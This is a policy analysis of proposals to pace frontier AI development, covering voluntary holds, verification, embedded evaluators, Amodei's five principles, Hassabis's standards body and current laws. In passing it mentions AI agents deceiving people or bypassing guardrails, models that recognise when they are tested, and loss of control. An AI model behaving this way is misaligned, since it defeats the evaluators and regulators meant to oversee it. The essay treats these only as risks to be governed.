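**Verification** doesn't help much if the companies choose only once, because A still gains by proceeding when it can see that B is holding. It helps when the hold lasts for some time and each company promises to hold only as long as the other does. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year. If A cheats and B proceeds once it finds out, A gains at a yearly rate of 11 before B's discovery and 4 afterwards. A then benefits from cheating only if it can hide it for more than about ten months. Evaluators inside both companies could probably detect it sooner. But B's threat to proceed isn't credible if B can no longer catch up, because proceeding would then only add to B's risk.

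**A lead over rivals** reduces what a developer loses by holding. If A is a year ahead and the hold lasts three months, B can't overtake A, and the 4 at stake might shrink to 1. A would then do better by holding whether or not B proceeded. This is the situation in which Anthropic would still pause under its current policy.

**A legal duty** to hold changes the result directly if the expected penalty for proceeding is greater than 1, because proceeding is worth 1 more than holding. The penalty itself must exceed 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 10 if they catch a tenth. A company's entire position was worth 10 at the start. An agency that can block a training run doesn't have to set a penalty large enough to deter companies, but it still has to find out about the run.

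The more companies make a voluntary promise, the less likely it is that all of them will keep it. If six companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all six keep it is only 53%. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as saying that "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk.

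### How small the leads are

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In the same sentence, quoted in CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model as Dario Amodei Reiterates Call*, he says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

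Amodei has a stake in these estimates, since a small lead over US competitors makes Anthropic's delay look more generous. But the first estimate agrees with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were only two points apart in the autumn.

The lead over Chinese models is harder to measure. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to regulation, says Chinese laboratories published the weights of new flagship models nearly every month this year. It puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the Respan Index. Astra came out in September and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the lead on that index was about two months. A single index is weak evidence, because developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests, and American companies have unreleased models that no public index covers.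 Still, anyone can download a model whose weights are public, so a gate at American companies has no effect on it.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run. But Anthropic and OpenAI also released new flagship models that month. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that both companies said they meant to slow this work, not stop it.

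Google had made no promise to wait, and companies had trained most of the autumn's models earlier, so these releases aren't evidence that Google broke an agreement. A training delay affects releases months later, when the delayed model would have come out. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which has already delayed some launches.

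OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. It also says that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. This is credible, and verification is supposed to provide that information.

### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps toward pacing the whole industry, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

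1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

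The order makes sense given the payoff table, because a company has little reason to trust an agreement unless it can see whether a rival is holding, and evaluators make that possible. But Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a joint promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement. A government could grant an exemption or impose the limit itself.

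### Amodei's five principles

By November Amodei was asking for legislation. He wants a law that applies only to companies at the frontier, meaning those that build the most capable models, and contains five elements:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses alignment, monitoring and security each time it begins to train a frontier model or to use one internally. It discloses serious incidents, and shares sensitive details with evaluators or regulators instead of publishing them.
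2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them. They can work for the government or for a licensed private organisation.
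4. **A speed limit.** A much more capable model has to wait before it can help build its successors.
5. **Pacing.** An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that pass them without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth element is the closest that any leading developer has come to proposing staged development as law. Under the second element, the agency acts because a particular model looks dangerous, whereas the fifth lets it stop a model that has passed a threshold even if nobody has shown that the model poses an imminent danger. The developer then has to prove that its safeguards are good enough, as it would under the strictest versions of a gate.

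Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He suggests that the agency could be CAISSI, which HotAir describes as the AI safety body of the US standards institute NIST. Diario TI points out that his essay proposes no values for the thresholds. The agency could therefore set them so high that they never stopped anything, or so low that they ended most frontier training. Blocking a training run early would also depend on forecasts of what the model could do.

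### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis made his proposal in July. He writes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI is probably only a few years away. Hindustan Times' *'Future is not yet written'* quotes him as saying that developers are "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race".

His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* reports that the industry would provide most of the new body's money, and that independent technical experts and open-source representatives would sit on its board. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that did well enough on them would count as frontier-class, whatever country it came from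 and whether its weights were public or private.

Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts by AI agents to deceive people or bypass guardrails. It would initially update the tests every quarter. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the situation were serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

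Hassabis's scheme mainly controls the release of models, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack unless the slowdown power had already been in use. He leaves open whether a company could refuse to join a slowdown. The scheme's advantages are that it could start without a new law and that its benchmarks would adjust to better training methods more easily than a compute threshold would.

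OpenAI's November statement names no enforcer for its two principles. It calls for common standards and accepts that interpreting them will take judgment, but doesn't say whose. Diario TI notes that the statement gives government no specific role. OpenAI isn't opposed to government involvement in general. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, with the United States in the lead. But without an enforcer, a shared limit doesn't change the payoffs in the table.

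### What existing rules can stop

**The EU AI Act** gives regulators the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and require developers to reduce serious risks. It can also restrict a model's availability in the European Union, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, and it gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run. The Commission also has little power over a model that an American company trains and uses only in the United States.

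**California's SB 53** requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. The law doesn't let California block a model, but the state can fine a company for breaking its own published framework. This makes a promise in the framework to halt at some level of danger slightly more than voluntary. However, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for companies worth around a trillion dollars, and a company can revise its framework if it publishes its reasons.

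**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and left mostly a duty to disclose. The law is now much closer to California's, though it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

**The White House Accord on Super Intelligence** is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported the signing on 29 September in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. A bad audit might embarrass a company into stopping, but the accord gives nobody the right to make it stop.

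| Rule or proposal | Can it stop training? | Can it stop release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No express power | Yes, within the EU |
| SB 53 (California) | No | No; disclosure, with small fines |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | No | No; disclosure, with small fines |
| White House accord | No | No; voluntary controls and audits |
| Amodei's five principles | Yes | Yes |
| Hassabis's standards body | Perhaps, by coordinating a slowdown | Yes, in the United States, once the tests become compulsory |
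| OpenAI's two principles | In theory, but with no enforcer | In theory, but with no enforcer |

None of the rules in the upper half of the table can hold a company at a gate before training.

The US government has sometimes acted without a dedicated law. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that fears about cyberattacks had forced officials to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In Anthropic's case, the White House imposed a temporary export ban, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. An alarmed government can therefore restrict a model quickly, but companies can't plan around improvised decisions, and outsiders can't easily check whether officials treat rivals alike.

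### Would incumbents write the rules?

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of its regulator or uses regulation to keep competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made a similar charge after Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that only large laboratories can afford the lawyers such rules require, so the incumbents would write the rules and shut others out.

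The concern about costs is valid. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies, and Lawfare describes him as repeatedly stressing that regulation should burden smaller firms less. Exempting the smaller company would mostly solve the problem, although a challenger's costs would still jump when it reached the frontier.

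Much depends on where the law draws that line. According to a complaint published by HotAir, sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress defines frontier models as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, while today's leading models use about 10²⁷. If this is accurate, the definition would cover models trained with as little as 1% of the leaders' computing power, and the threshold would be a tenth of California's, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's description. Legislators could fix this by raising the threshold, adding a minimum revenue as California did, or defining frontier models by measured ability, as Hassabis suggests.

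HotAir also claims that the organisations qualified to audit AI companies share funders, friends and a social movement with Anthropic. Much of the article is insinuation, but rivals could reasonably object to evaluators with close ties to one competitor. A licensing agency could require evaluators to disclose such ties and bar them from assessing companies in which they have an interest. The body Hassabis proposes has a related weakness, because it would get most of its money from the companies it tested. A compulsory levy would be safer than contributions a company could withdraw after a bad result.

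Le Pogam also criticises Amodei for writing at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is overstated, since Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". But a government could use the power to block training to favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. A law that grants this power should require the agency to publish its reasons and let companies appeal to a court.

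### Should companies set their own pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei probably means what he says, but thinks Amodei is the wrong person to decide. Karpf argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also thinks Amodei has consistently asked for regulations that give Anthropic an advantage, such as making rivals adopt tests it already runs.

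Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators. Amodei models them on the supervisors embedded in banks, but Karpf argues that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. They could be paid the same as the engineers if the company's funders covered their salaries, but then they would depend on the people they are checking. He thinks they would end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed, than bank supervisors.

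The evidence on METR's independence from Anthropic is mixed so far. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a research threshold that the company said they had not reached, and Constantin reports that Anthropic has since said it meets that threshold. A fully captured evaluator probably wouldn't have published the disagreement. But Anthropic also decided which of METR's evidence the public could see. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

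Amodei concedes much of this in his November essay. He now says no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants compulsory evaluation by people who may work directly for the government. Paying evaluators from public funds, giving them long contracts and temporarily banning them from joining companies they have assessed would deal with much of what remains, though the ban would also make recruitment harder.

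It is unclear whether Anthropic will support the law its chief executive describes. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, who calls Amodei's essay very good but says the company has to be judged on its actions. The only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted, an industry draft from October, would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Amodei rejects the imminent-risk condition in his fifth principle, and he now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

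Companies can change their minds in two months, and the essay may reflect a real change. Bullock proposes a fair test, which is to write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic publicly supports it. He predicts that Anthropic won't.

### Would China hold back?

President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek account of Amodei's proposals. HotAir argues that pacing is impossible because an American law would bind only American laboratories and because Chinese companies would never admit Western auditors.

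HotAir offers some evidence about Chinese intentions. Two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers from Chinese universities, ByteDance and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai published a five-stage plan for AI that improves itself. When Amodei called for a slowdown, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". But China's own AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend toward recursive self-improvement. The government therefore seems to recognise the danger, even if it distrusts American proposals for dealing with it.

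Amodei proposes slowing China down as well. He would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and protect model weights and research secrets from theft. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An American delay would itself slow Chinese developers if they rely heavily on copying American models, but not if they now make most of their own advances.

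The size of the lead limits how much delay domestic rules can justify. A single 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead or a quarter of a twelve-month one. A second wait would use up the rest of the six-month lead, unless export controls had lengthened it in the meantime. Domestic rules can therefore justify one or two short delays without China's help, but a hold of several years needs an agreement with China.

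Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research, while people kept access to present systems. Verification is central because the two governments don't trust each other. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee, is fairly pessimistic about the prospects for restraint. It is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, and the hardest problems it describes are international. But it also argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

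Export controls may get in the way of an agreement, since Chinese leaders are less likely to accept limits proposed by a country that is trying to hold them back. But the controls may also make an agreement more attractive, because the United States could offer to ease them in return. ITPro reports that China wants a global AI organisation open to every country and not led by the United States, and that the only reason Hassabis gives foreign developers to submit to an American body is access to the American market. Market access matters little to a company that gives its weights away. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. This is a modest start, because neither side has to slow its AI development to use the hotline.

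### Too weak for the danger

Other critics take Amodei's warnings more seriously than they think he does. Mowshowitz says Amodei has to believe that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small, and that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If this belief is false, well-run companies could follow all five principles and still lose control of a system.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, considers the proposed waiting periods too short. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". He is right about the initial wait, but an agency could make the plan much stricter by lengthening the wait and blocking any model that passed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Amodei left those decisions to the agency, though, so Yoon has no particular reason to expect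 strict ones.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what a model might do, so companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". Their criticism applies to every scheme that relies on testing, and it is most persuasive for models that can recognise a test. An agency could respond by refusing approval whenever the evidence was unclear. That rule would often mean stopping with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose measured time horizon ranged from hours to years.

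The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities rather than leave the choice to an agency. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The pause would remove the prisoner's dilemma between American companies if the government could detect violations, but it would not restrain foreign ones. The permanent ban would rule out the benefits of superintelligence even if researchers later learned to control it.

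Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said AI will be a top priority. Stanton quotes two academics who disagree about what will follow. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so even the mildest of these proposals would then need many Republican votes.
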